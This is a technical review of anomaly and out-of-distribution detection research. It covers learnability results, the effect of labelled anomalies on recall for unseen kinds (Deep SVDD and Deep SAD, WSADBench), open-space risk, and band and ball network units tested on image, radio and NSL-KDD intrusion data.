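In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when an algorithm can succeed with only normal training data. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs from outside the training distribution. With a single normal class, it is the same task as anomaly detection. The researchers call the task learnable if an algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best classifier available to it as the amount of normal data grows. A single rate of improvement must hold for every combination of normal data and anomalies under consideration.

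They derive a necessary condition from the share of anomalies in use, α. A detector's overall error is:

(1 − α) × (share of normal data rejected) + α × (share of anomalies accepted)

The training data contain no information about α, the share of anomalies in the test data, so the algorithm must use one rule for all values of α. Accepting everything gives zero error if there are no anomalies, and rejecting everything does if there are only anomalies. A single rule can therefore match the best classifier at every mixture only if it has zero error on both classes, which is impossible when they overlap. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable when the range of cases includes every possible distribution. With one normal class and the usual neural networks, a single case with overlap is enough to make detection unlearnable.

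This standard is demanding because it compares the algorithm with a classifier chosen in full knowledge of the anomalies. "Not learnable" means that no algorithm can be sure of matching the best classifier, but a detector may still be useful. For example, the bell curves centred on 0 and 4 overlap, so the theorem rules out learnability, yet the normal-only rule catches 96% of the anomalies.

Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result that holds even when normal data and anomalies never overlap, under mild conditions on the classifier. One condition is that the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable.

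They also find conditions for success:

- If normal data and anomalies never overlap and there are finitely many possible inputs, a large enough neural network makes detection learnable.
- If there are finitely many possible normal distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when one classifier can be nearly the best on the normal data and on every kind of anomaly that might accompany them.
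- If the combined density of normal data and anomalies stays between fixed limits, detection is learnable when some classifier in a suitably limited family makes no errors.

In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues extend the analysis to AUROC, a measure that does not depend on the share of anomalies, and show that impossibility results hold for it as well. In both papers they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

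Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that these results are too pessimistic about practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where an engineer can say in advance how much normal data will be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the algorithm always reaches the desired accuracy given enough normal data, but no fixed amount is enough for every case.

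| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data and anomalies do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance separates them | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of either class varies smoothly to a known degree | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex (no dents or holes), in two or more dimensions | No | No |
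| As above, and normal data have a density | Yes | No |

The method for the second row draws a ball around each normal training example, with a radius equal to the known gap, and accepts only inputs inside a ball. No anomaly can fall inside one, so recall is always 100%. As more normal examples arrive, the balls cover more of the normal region and false alarms decline.

If no gap separates normal data from anomalies, an anomaly could lie between any two training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri consider cases where all the anomalies lie at one unknown point. An algorithm cannot identify that point from a sample of normal data, so it must either reject large areas it has not sampled or risk accepting every anomaly. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would suffice for learning if some available classifier made no errors. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove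 that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α), where α is the proportion of inputs that are anomalies. If 10% of inputs are anomalies, this limit is 9%, barely better than the 10% error from accepting everything.

One suggestion, left for future research, is that detectors work in practice because real data have helpful properties such as gaps. This is plausible for jeeps and drones, but much less so for an intruder with a stolen password, who is trying to close the gap by behaving like the account's owner.

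### Learning from unlabelled data in use

Scott and Blanchard propose a way round the missing h₂. Once a detector is in use, its operator can collect unlabelled inputs, which are a mixture of normal data and whatever anomalies are now occurring. If anomalies make up a share π of the mixture, its density is h_mix = (1 − π)h₁ + πh₂, and dividing by h₁ gives:

h_mix(x) / h₁(x) = (1 − π) + π × h₂(x) / h₁(x)

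The left side rises whenever h₂/h₁ rises, so ranking inputs by either gives the same order. With unlimited data, a classifier trained to separate the old normal data from the new mixture therefore ranks inputs as well as one trained on the true anomalies. This works for any kind of anomaly, including those in the middle of the normal range, if there are enough of them to make some values more common than expected.

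The method cannot help with the first case of a new anomaly, because the mixture must already contain anomalies of that kind. It also needs a lot of data when anomalies are rare. Scott and Blanchard's error bound grows in proportion to 1/π, where π is the fraction of inputs that are anomalies, so if one input in a thousand is an anomaly, the bound multiplies estimation errors by a thousand.

Normal data must also stay the same. If recent inputs include more values near the edge of the normal range than before, either the normal data have shifted or anomalies that resemble those values have arrived. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that no rule based on unlabelled data can tell these apart. A procedure that reliably keeps false positives within a limit when normal data shift must therefore miss some of the anomalies when they are the cause. Its guaranteed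 recall has a ceiling below 100%, and this ceiling falls towards the false positive limit as anomalies make up more of the data.

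## What labelled anomalies do to the detection of other kinds

A plain classifier misses new anomalies because it learns only how normal data differs from the known anomalies. Other detectors start from a description of normal data and use labelled anomalies to adjust it. This usually improves detection of the labelled kinds, but the effect on other kinds depends on which anomalies are labelled. With one such detector, recall on an unseen kind rose by 91 percentage points in one experiment and fell by 63 in another.

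### Pulling normal data in and pushing known anomalies away

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced a normal-only detector called Deep SVDD, short for "deep support vector data description", in *Deep One-Class Classification*. A neural network turns each input x into a list of numbers, φ(x), which can be treated as a point in space. The engineer fixes a centre c, and training adjusts the network so that normal examples land close to it. The squared distance from the centre is:

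d(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

Training minimises the average of d(x) over the normal examples, plus a small penalty on large network weights. After training, d(x) is the anomaly score. To bring all the normal examples close to one point, the network has to rely on features they share, so an input without those features should land further from that point.

Training does not guarantee this, because it includes no anomalies. The network could even learn to send every input to c, which would make all the distances zero and the detector useless. To prevent this, Ruff and colleagues fix c at the untrained network's average output. They also remove the network's bias terms, which are constants that allow a layer to produce the same output whatever the input.

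A year later, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019) extended the method to labelled anomalies in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*. The new detector, Deep SAD, keeps the pull on normal examples and adds a push on each labelled anomaly a. With n normal examples and m labelled anomalies, training minimises:

[sum of d(x) over normal examples + η × sum of 1/d(a) over labelled anomalies] / (n + m)

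The penalty on large weights stays, and η sets how much the labelled anomalies count. Ruff and colleagues found that η = 1 worked well. They also tried subtracting d(a) instead of adding 1/d(a), but training then diverged, because pushing an anomaly further out always reduced the total.

With the reciprocal, the push on an anomaly is proportional to 1/d(a)², so it weakens as the anomaly moves away. An anomaly at d = 0.1 gets a push 10,000 times as strong as one at d = 10. Labelled anomalies that the network initially places among the normal data therefore have by far the most influence on training.

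The labels are used only during training. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) applies the same statistical procedure to both detectors because they share a scoring rule and differ only in how the network was trained.

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SAD on three image collections with ten classes each: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). In each experiment, one class was normal, and one of the other nine supplied the labelled anomalies, which made up 5% of the training data. The test anomalies came from all nine. The AUROC figures below are averages over 90 experiments, one for each pairing of a normal class with a known anomaly class.

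| Images | Deep SVDD (normal-only) | Deep SAD | Plain classifier | Deep SAD on unseen classes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.928 | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0.963 |
| Clothing | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.768 | 0.893 |
| Photographs | 0.609 | 0.779 | 0.635 | 0.751 |

The last column is calculated from the overall AUROC, A. When the classes are the same size, A is the mean of the nine class results. The known class can score at most 1, so the eight unseen classes must average at least (9A − 1)/8.

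On the photographs, the labels raised the average for unseen classes by at least 0.14. On clothing, the lower limit for that average is almost the same as the normal-only result, so the whole improvement could have come from the known class.

Labelling a wider variety of anomalies also helped. In a version of the photograph test with some unlabelled anomalies mixed into the normal data, Deep SAD's AUROC rose from 0.718 with one known class to 0.804 with five. Part of that rise occurred simply because five of the nine test classes were then known, instead of one.

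Ruff and colleagues concluded that a detector should always use labelled examples when some are available. Their averages support this for a user who cares about overall performance and expects a similar mix of anomalies. But an average can stay the same when recall falls sharply on one kind of anomaly and rises sharply on another.

### Measuring the effect on each kind separately

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) looked for such hidden losses in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*. They define the relative scoring bias of two detectors as the difference in their recall at the same false positive rate. When the comparison is between a detector with labelled anomalies and its normal-only counterpart:

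Relative scoring bias = recall with labelled anomalies − recall without them

A positive value means the labels helped. Ye and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 5% by setting each detector's threshold so that 5% of normal inputs score above it.

If the scores follow bell curves, recall depends on four numbers: the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the normal scores, and the mean μₐ and standard deviation σₐ of the anomaly scores. A formula equivalent to theirs is:

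Recall = Φ((μₐ − μ₀ − 1.645σ₀) / σₐ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and 1.645 is the value with 5% of the curve above it. Suppose normal scores have a mean of 0, anomaly scores have a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Recall is then 91%. If training with labels doubles the spread of the normal scores, the threshold has to rise from 1.645 to 3.29 to keep 5% of them above it. Recall falls to 39%, although the anomalies' own scores have not changed. The relative scoring bias is −52 percentage points.

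Ye and colleagues also calculate how many validation examples a reliable estimate needs. If a fraction α of the examples are anomalies, the number needed grows in proportion to 1/(α²ε²), where ε is the tolerated error, so halving ε takes four times as many examples. The estimate applies only to the kinds of anomaly in the validation set, so a good result does not rule out a loss on other kinds.

### Subtle and obvious training anomalies

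The experiments covered six detectors. Deep SVDD and an autoencoder were trained only on normal data, and the other four used labelled anomalies. Deep SAD and the hypersphere classifier build on Deep SVDD's idea of a centre, while the supervised autoencoder and the autoencoding binary classifier build on reconstruction error.

For each dataset, Ye and colleagues chose one normal class and one class of labelled anomalies, then measured recall on every anomaly class separately. They did this with labelled anomalies that looked similar to the normal data and again with ones that looked very different, averaging the results over 100 runs.

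In the clothing images, tops were the normal class. The training data contained 6,000 tops and 600 labelled anomalies. The anomalies were either shirts, which look much like tops, or sneakers, which do not.

| Test anomaly | Deep SVDD | Deep SAD trained with shirts | Deep SAD trained with sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 0.09 | 0.71 (known) | 0.11 |
| Pullover | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Coat | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
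| Dress | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Bag | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Trousers | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Boot | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Sandal | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Sneaker | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.00 (known) |

Training with shirts as labelled anomalies made the detector far better at catching pullovers and coats, but it missed most boots, which the detector trained only on normal data had nearly always caught. Mean recall across the eight unseen classes rose from 0.38 to 0.40, so anyone who looked only at that mean would conclude that the labels had made almost no difference.

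Labelled sneakers did much less harm. Recall rose sharply on the other footwear and on bags and stayed about the same elsewhere, except that the hypersphere classifier's recall on trousers fell from 0.32 to 0.11.

The same pattern is stronger in the radio data. Each input is a spectrogram, a grid of signal strength over 125 time steps and 128 frequencies. The normal class is ordinary use of a mobile phone network, and the anomalies are four kinds of misuse. Two of them transmit on a narrow frequency band and look similar to normal traffic, while the other two use a wide band and look very different.

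| Test anomaly | Deep SVDD | Deep SAD trained with narrowband (10 ms) | Deep SAD trained with wideband (clear path) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband (10 ms) | 0.03 | 0.99 (known) | 0.06 |
| Narrowband (5 ms) | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Wideband (blocked path) | 0.99 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Wideband (clear path) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 (known) |

The narrowband labels helped the detector catch many narrowband attacks it had missed without them, but made it miss about half of the wideband attacks. Recall on wideband attacks also fell sharply for the other three detectors trained with labelled anomalies, to between 0.43 and 0.54. The wideband labels did no harm but helped little, because the normal-only detector already caught wideband attacks and the labels did not improve its detection of narrowband ones.

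The value of the narrowband labels depends on the mix of attacks. If all four kinds are equally common, the labels raise overall recall from 0.51 to 0.70. If the known kind disappears and the other three are equally common, the labels lower recall from 0.67 to 0.60. An operator could also run both detectors and respond to an alarm from either. This would catch at least 93% of every kind of misuse, with a false positive rate of at most 10%.

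The results were milder on satellite measurements of land, where the normal class was very damp grey soil. Training with damp grey soil as the labelled anomalies raised Deep SAD's recall on red soil from 0.67 to 0.92 and on grey soil from 0.45 to 0.92. However, it lowered recall on soil with vegetation stubble from 0.40 to 0.19 and on cotton crops from 0.96 to 0.80. When the labelled anomalies were red soil, recall rose on every class. The detectors based on reconstruction caught almost nothing in several of these classes, with or without labels, so their results add little evidence.

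### Why a subtle anomaly can disturb the rest

Deep SAD's training objective may explain this, because it pushes labelled anomalies hardest when they lie among the tops. Deep SVDD caught only 9% of shirts, so it must have placed most of them there. To separate shirts from tops, the network has to change the features it relies on, and the new features may be poor at distinguishing a boot from a top. Sneakers were already further out on average, so the network could push them away without changing as much.

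A higher threshold may also explain some of the missed boots. Deep SAD still missed 29% of shirts after training on them, so shirts and tops overlap. Pushing shirts outwards probably moves some shirt-like tops outwards too, which would raise the threshold needed to keep the false positive rate at 5%. A boot could then fall below the threshold even if its distance from the centre stayed the same. Recall alone is not enough to determine which of these effects mattered more.

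Measuring distance from a centre does not ensure that unfamiliar inputs get high scores, because the network can map them close to the centre. The result can resemble the failure that Lau and colleagues describe in plain classifiers, where an input passes as normal because it looks even less like the known anomalies than normal data does.

Labelling two kinds of anomaly instead of one avoided much of the loss in recall. When a tenth of the labelled anomalies were sneakers and the rest were shirts, Deep SAD's recall on boots was 0.87, compared with 0.29 for shirts alone. Recall on sandals was 0.84 instead of 0.26, and the gains on pullovers and coats remained. But recall on trousers, which look rather unlike both shirts and sneakers, stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 in every mixture that Ye and colleagues tried, well below the 0.32 from normal-only training. So a few labelled examples of a second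 kind can preserve recall on similar kinds, but not necessarily on others.

An anomaly's similarity to the known kind only roughly predicts how training on the known kind will affect its detection. By Ye and colleagues' measure, dresses and bags are equally far from shirts, yet training with shirts raised recall on dresses and lowered it on bags. The study also uses only one similar and one dissimilar class of labelled anomalies per dataset. Averaging over 100 runs rules out luck in training as the cause of the large changes, but shirts and sneakers differ in more than their distance from tops.

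### A classifier that learned to look for blue

Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) give a simpler example of biased labels in *Reimagining Anomalies*. They coloured handwritten digits in seven colours and counted a digit as normal if it was red or if it was the digit one, so a green seven is an anomaly. They then trained a classifier with only the blue anomalies as counter-examples. Its AUROC over all anomalies was 0.75, compared with 0.98 for their reference detector.

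The reference was also a classifier with the same training objective, but its counter-examples were coloured handwritten letters. The fall from 0.98 to 0.75 therefore measures the effect of replacing a varied set of counter-examples with a narrow one. It does not show that labelling the blue anomalies was worse than labelling nothing, because the reference was not a normal-only detector.

The two seem about equal in the closest available comparison. Deep SVDD, trained without any anomalies, had an average AUROC of 0.769 on the coloured digits. That average covers seven definitions of normal, so the AUROC for this one may be higher or lower.

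The classifier had some success on the other colours. If the six colours besides red each supply a sixth of the test anomalies, and the classifier ranks the blue ones perfectly, the other five must average about 0.70 to produce the overall 0.75. An average of 0.70 is better than guessing, but too low for most uses.

To find out what the classifier had learned, Liznerski and colleagues trained a second network to alter an anomaly until the detector classified it as normal. With the reference detector, the altered images showed red digits or ones, as they should. With the classifier trained on blue anomalies, only the blue zero became roughly normal. The altered cyan five and yellow eight did not look normal to a person, although the classifier labelled them normal. Liznerski and colleagues conclude that the classifier had become biased towards treating blue as the sign of an anomaly.

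### How current methods compare on unseen kinds

An engineer with a few labelled anomalies now has many alternatives to Deep SAD. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 36 algorithms on 61 datasets in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, which introduces the WSADBench benchmark. The algorithms included detectors designed for a small number of labelled anomalies, which they call specialised methods, and general-purpose classifiers. The classifiers included boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and need no separate training for each new one.

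The specialised methods had an advantage only when labels were very scarce. On tabular data with 1% of the training anomalies labelled, the specialised method DevNet had an average precision of 0.555, ahead of the boosted-tree method CatBoost at 0.521 and Deep SAD at 0.379. With 10% labelled, CatBoost scored 0.715 and DevNet 0.666, while the foundation model TabPFN reached 0.770. These tests did not separate known from unseen anomalies.

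Yao and colleagues ran a separate test for unseen anomalies. They list six of the 61 datasets for it, because it requires normal data with several distinct kinds of anomaly. The six cover medical images and flaws in carpet and metal nuts, among other things. Some are small, with 89 test anomalies in the carpet set and 93 in the metal nut set.

Yao and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce the measurements to the main directions in which they vary, and measured how far each kind of anomaly lies from the centre of the normal data. They then chose which kinds to label and which to withhold, and gradually raised the share of unseen kinds among the test anomalies from 0% to 100%.

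| Known anomalies | Unseen anomalies | Specialised methods against foundation models |
|---|---|---|
| Far from normal | Near normal | Ahead when all test anomalies are known, behind once a moderate share is unseen |
| Near normal | Far from normal | Behind throughout |
| Near normal | Near normal | Behind throughout |

In the first case, three specialised methods, DevNet, PReNet and FEAWAD, began with the highest average precision but then dropped sharply, below both the foundation models and the boosted trees. Those general-purpose methods declined more slowly and remained competitive when almost every test anomaly was unseen.

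In this case, as the share of unseen anomalies rises, the test also contains more anomalies that look nearly normal. These are harder for any detector, so part of the drop is not due to novelty. The change in ranking is better evidence than the drop, because all the methods were run on the same test.

In a map of anomaly scores for the metal nuts, DevNet gave high scores only in small areas around the known anomalies and scored the unseen ones near zero, even when they were close to the known ones. A foundation model called LimiX gave high scores to both known and unseen anomalies. Yao and colleagues infer that the specialised methods memorise particular anomalies instead of learning a general pattern.

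GANomaly, which relies mainly on rebuilding normal data, was much less affected by the share of unseen anomalies. Its average precision rose when the unseen kinds were far from normal and therefore easy to spot. It was still not a good choice, because its results were usually no better than those of ordinary methods trained only on normal data. It also raised too many false alarms on the metal nuts.

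### Why the studies seem to disagree

Ye and colleagues warn about labelled anomalies that resemble normal data, but in WSADBench the large reversal happens when the labelled anomalies are far from normal. Differences between the two studies' baselines explain most of this conflict.

In the radio data, Deep SAD trained on wideband attacks caught all of them, but only 6% and 3% of the two narrowband kinds. Ye and colleagues count this as harmless because the detector trained only on normal data caught just 3% and 2%. In WSADBench, Deep SAD would start with excellent results on known anomalies, but its recall would fall sharply as narrowband attacks replaced wideband ones, to about 0.52 when half of the attacks were narrowband. The labels neither caused nor removed its weakness on narrowband attacks, and a detector that could catch them would overtake it.

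Similarly, the lack of a reversal when known anomalies lie near the normal data does not show that such labels are safe. The specialised methods were already behind before any unseen anomalies appeared, so no reversal was possible. To find out whether the labels did harm, Yao and colleagues would have had to compare each specialised method with the same method trained without labels, as Ye and colleagues did.

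The results also depend on the measure used. Ye and colleagues report recall at one threshold for one kind of anomaly at a time. The three other studies use average precision and AUROC, which cover many thresholds, and they pool several kinds of anomaly. Pooling can hide losses on one kind behind gains on another, as it did for clothing, where the mean did not change.

Even for a single kind of anomaly, a modest fall in AUROC can hide a large fall in recall. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous examples both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the gap between their means shrinks from 2.5 to 1.3. AUROC falls from 0.96 to 0.82, but recall at a false positive rate of 5% falls from 80% to 37%.

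"Near" also has different meanings in these studies. Ye and colleagues measure the distance between classes, including the distance from each unseen class to the known one. Yao and colleagues measure only the distance from the centre of the normal data, and two anomalies can be equally far from that centre in opposite directions. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the classifier trained on anomalies around 4 would catch unseen ones at 5 but miss those at −5, although a measure based only on distance from normal would group them together.

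## Drawing a closed boundary around normal data

The classifier in the one-dimensional example accepted an input at −10 because nothing limited how far its normal side extended. One remedy is to make the region a detector accepts end at a finite distance from the normal data in every direction. Researchers call this a closed decision region. A detector with a closed region rejects any input far enough from the normal data, even one that resembles no known anomaly.

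### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the first formal account of the danger that a classifier accepts regions where it has seen nothing. Open set recognition means recognising certain classes while rejecting inputs from classes that were absent from training. With one class of interest, it is close to anomaly detection with some known anomalies. They call the space far from the known data "open space", and define:

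Open space risk = volume of accepted open space / volume of all accepted space

They want a classifier that minimises open space risk plus a weighted measure of its errors on the training data. Without the second term, a detector could eliminate open space risk by accepting only a tiny region around one training example, but it would then reject nearly all normal data.

A linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a plane as far from both as possible, has a very high open space risk. Suppose the training data fit inside a circle of radius 1, and a larger circle of radius 100 has the same centre. An SVM whose boundary runs through the centre accepts half of the larger circle, and 99.99% of the accepted area lies outside the smaller one.

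Scheirer and colleagues instead propose the 1-vs-set machine, which adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only the slab between them. A slab one unit wide through the centre covers about 0.6% of the large circle. They conclude that the slab's risk falls to zero as the outer circle grows, which is true only if risk is the accepted area divided by the area of the whole circle. By their original ratio, the risk is still about 99%, because most of the slab also lies far from the data. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) similarly objects that the slab still extends to infinity.

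Curved boundaries do not always solve the problem. An SVM can use a radial basis function, which responds most strongly at one point and fades with distance in every direction. Its score for an input x is then:

f(x) = sum over training examples of yᵢαᵢ exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 for a normal example and −1 for a known anomaly, αᵢ is the example's weight, γ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance, and b is a constant. The SVM accepts x if f(x) is positive. Far from all the training examples, the exponentials approach zero, so f(x) approaches b. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) use this in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* to prove that the accepted region is bounded if and only if b is negative. Ordinary training can give b either sign, so they changed the training objective to make it negative.

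Even a bounded region may be far too large. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) points out that if the inputs have fixed limits, as pixel values do, and a network uses only bounded functions, all its internal features fall inside a finite box. A classifier that accepted the whole box would technically have bounded open space risk but would never reject anything.

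### Half-spaces, bands and balls

In their work on non-separable classification, Lau and colleagues compare three kinds of unit from which an engineer can build a neural network:

| Unit | Accepts x when | Accepted region |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space | w·x + b ≥ 0 | Everything on one side of a plane |
| Band | \|w·x + b\| ≤ ε | Everything within a fixed distance of a plane |
| Ball (radial basis function) | ‖x − c‖ ≤ r | Everything within a fixed distance of a point |

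The weights w set the direction of the plane, and b sets its position. Lau and colleagues call the use of bands "equality separation" because a point lies in the band when w·x + b equals or nearly equals zero.

A band can express a relation that normal data obey. Suppose a machine has two switches and exactly one should be on, so the normal states are (0,1) and (1,0). No straight line separates these from the faulty states (0,0) and (1,1), so a single half-space unit cannot learn the distinction. This is the textbook XOR problem. But the normal states lie on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and the faulty ones don't, so a single band around that line separates the two groups.

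For training, a network needs a smooth version of the band. Lau and colleagues use the "bump" activation:

B(z) = exp(−z² / 2σ²), where z = w·x + b

The output is 1 on the plane and falls towards 0 on both sides. With a threshold of 0.5, the band extends 1.18σ/‖w‖ on either side of the plane, so a larger σ widens it. Networks with such units date back to a 1993 thesis by Gary Flake. Lau and colleagues added an analysis of how the units combine to enclose normal data.

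In anomaly detection, the band is no more flexible than the half-space, because the normal class always goes inside the band. With n measurements, both have a VC dimension of n + 1, so the standard bounds on how much training data a classifier needs are the same for both. If an engineer could choose which class goes inside the band, its VC dimension would be between 2n + 1 and 2n + 3.

### Closing numbers

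Lau and colleagues define the closing number of a type of unit as the smallest number of units whose overlap can have a positive, finite volume. In n dimensions, this number is n + 1 for half-spaces, n for bands and 1 for balls.

In two dimensions, the half-planes x ≥ −1 and y ≥ −1 overlap in an unbounded region that includes the point (1000, 1000). Adding a third half-plane, x + y ≤ 1, reduces this region to a triangle. Two bands are enough to enclose a bounded region. The bands |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1 enclose a square, and bands at other angles enclose a parallelogram. One ball unit gives a circle.

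Fewer than n bands cannot close a region, because there is always a direction perpendicular to all their weight vectors. Moving an input in that direction leaves every w·x unchanged, so if the bands accept one point, they accept an endless line of points through it.

In n dimensions, n bands form a closed region unless their weight vectors are linearly dependent, as when two bands are parallel, and almost any small change to the weights removes the dependence. Half-spaces must also face the right way. If three half-planes all contain the centre of the normal data and face in random directions, they enclose it with probability 1/4. For n + 1 half-spaces in n dimensions, the probability is 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Trained weights are not random, but ordinary training does not reward a network for closing the region.

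The closing number sets a minimum width for each layer. A layer with fewer band units than inputs must leave some directions open. A wide enough layer can still leave the region open, because the next layer usually adds the outputs. If a network accepts an input when two bumps sum to at least 1.5, both must be at least 0.5, and the region is closed. If the threshold is 0.9, one bump is enough, and the region is a cross whose arms extend forever.

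*A Multiplicative Neural Network Architecture* (2026) describes units that multiply such responses instead of adding them. A product is large only if every factor is, so when each factor responds along an endless strip, the product is large only in the limited region where the strips overlap. A later anomaly detector by Lau and colleagues has a layer of bump units followed by a ball unit centred on the point where every bump unit outputs 1.

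As Lau and colleagues acknowledge, closing numbers also concern only whether a region is finite, not whether it fits the data closely. Suppose normal data fill a ball of radius 1 in ten dimensions, and ten bands enclose it in the smallest possible cube. The ball takes up 0.25% of the cube. The rest is mostly corners, where the detector would accept anomalies.

### Why ball units are hard to train

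Ball units have the lowest closing number, but a network made of them may hardly learn. If a ball unit's response is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from its centre, then an input that differs from the centre by 1 on each of n measurements has d² = n. The response is 0.37 with two measurements, about 0.00003 with 21, and about 10⁻²⁶ with 120. The training signal shrinks with the response, so training barely moves the centre.

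A band unit first combines all the measurements into one weighted sum, which stays moderate if the weights are scaled to the number of inputs. Its training signal can vanish far from the plane, so Lau and colleagues recommend starting with a wide band. They found that results still varied with the initial weights.

### The concentric-circle test

Lau and colleagues' first test of unseen anomalies used 100 artificial points in two dimensions. Normal points lay on a circle of radius 1, known anomalies on a circle of radius 2, and unseen anomalies on a circle of radius 0.5, inside the normal ring.

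To pass this test, a detector has to learn that normal points form a ring. A closed region is not enough, because a filled disc of radius 1.5 separates the training data perfectly but classifies every unseen anomaly as normal.

The table gives average precision over 20 runs for networks with two hidden layers. Rows show the type of output unit, and columns show the type of hidden unit. Leaky ReLU is a common unit that responds strongly on one side of a plane. The average precision expected by chance is 0.75.

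| Output unit | Leaky ReLU | Band | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Band | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Ball | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The most conventional network, with a half-space output and leaky ReLU hidden units, did worse than chance. It had learned from anomalies outside the ring, so it probably rated points inside the ring as more normal than the normal data. Bands helped, but the best network combined a band output with ball-shaped hidden units. In about half of its runs, it placed the unseen anomalies at least eight times as far from the output plane as normal points. Only one of the 20 networks made entirely of ball units separated them that well.

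Among simpler methods, an SVM with a radial basis function scored 0.54, while a band unit with the same function scored 1.00. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours, also scored 1.00 without using labels, but it scored only 0.84 on the training data, which suggests that its boundary was poor elsewhere.

### Network attacks

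The most informative experiment used NSL-KDD, a public collection of network connections. Lau and colleagues trained detectors on normal connections and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. The test also included three kinds of attack absent from training: probes, which scan a network for weaknesses; privilege escalation, in which a user gains an administrator's rights; and remote access attacks, which break in from outside. The figures are average precision with anomalies as the target.

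| Detector | Denial of service (known) | Probe | Privilege escalation | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.435 | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.220 |
| Network with half-space units | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.016 | 0.180 |
| Network with band units | 0.974 | 0.717 | 0.045 | 0.510 |
| Network with ball units | 0.356 | 0.213 | 0.010 | 0.228 |
| SVM with radial basis function | 0.959 | 0.787 | 0.037 | 0.524 |
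| One-class SVM, all training data without labels | 0.779 | 0.827 | 0.405 | 0.760 |
| One-class SVM, normal data only | 0.835 | 0.849 | 0.382 | 0.745 |
| Isolation forest, normal data only | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.039 | 0.438 |

Replacing half-space units with bands raised average precision on remote access attacks from 0.180, which is below chance, to 0.510. It also improved detection of the known attacks. The bands made little difference on probes.

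The two networks in this comparison also used different training objectives. The half-space network minimised logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the band network minimised squared error. The band network still scored higher on remote access when both used the same loss, with 0.446 against 0.180 for logistic loss and 0.510 against 0.133 for squared error. Its scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.12.

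Comparisons with older methods weaken the case for bands more seriously. The ordinary SVM did about as well as the band network on remote access and slightly better on probes. The one-class SVM, which fits a boundary without labels, did better than the band network on all three unseen kinds but worse on the known attacks. It did better on the unseen kinds whether Lau and colleagues fitted it to all the training data or only to the normal part. An isolation forest, which looks for inputs that a few random splits can separate from the rest, nearly matched the band network on known attacks when fitted to normal data alone, and scored 0.957 on all the attacks together, against 0.941 for the band network.

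These results therefore give an engineer who is mainly worried about new attacks little reason to choose the band network over a normal-only detector. Bands are more useful to someone who already has a neural network trained on labelled attacks and wants it to generalise better. Even then, the gain depends on the training method. When Lau and colleagues used Deep SAD, which pushes labelled anomalies away from a centre, bands raised the score on remote access from 0.447 to 0.509 but lowered it on privilege escalation from 0.100 to 0.047.

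Closed regions cannot explain the improvement on remote access either. The networks had 60 hidden units, about half the number of inputs, so the bands left at least half of the directions open. Lau and colleagues chose the narrow layer to imitate the compression that real data often require. Limiting the region in some directions may have been enough to catch more attacks, but the experiment did not test whether closing it completely would have caught even more.

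The ball network scored near chance on the unseen attacks and below chance on the known ones. Its training error stayed far above the other networks', so it had failed to learn even the training data. The ball shape itself did not cause this. The one-class SVM uses the same kind of function, but it centres the function on training examples, and its training problem has a single best solution. Ball units also reached 0.935 on the known attacks with Deep SAD, which starts from a network already trained to compress and rebuild its inputs.

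The highest score on privilege escalation in the full comparison, 0.503 for Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-set machine, is misleading. The machine gives only a yes or no answer, and Lau and colleagues warn that average precision may not suit it. If a detector gives every input the same score, joining the ends of its precision-recall curve with a straight line produces an area of (1 + chance)/2. For the four kinds of attack, this formula gives 0.717, 0.600, 0.503 and 0.610, exactly the scores the 1-vs-set machine received, so those scores are no evidence that it detected anything. Tied scores could also have inflated the one-class SVM's high result on privilege escalation, if many inputs shared its top score.

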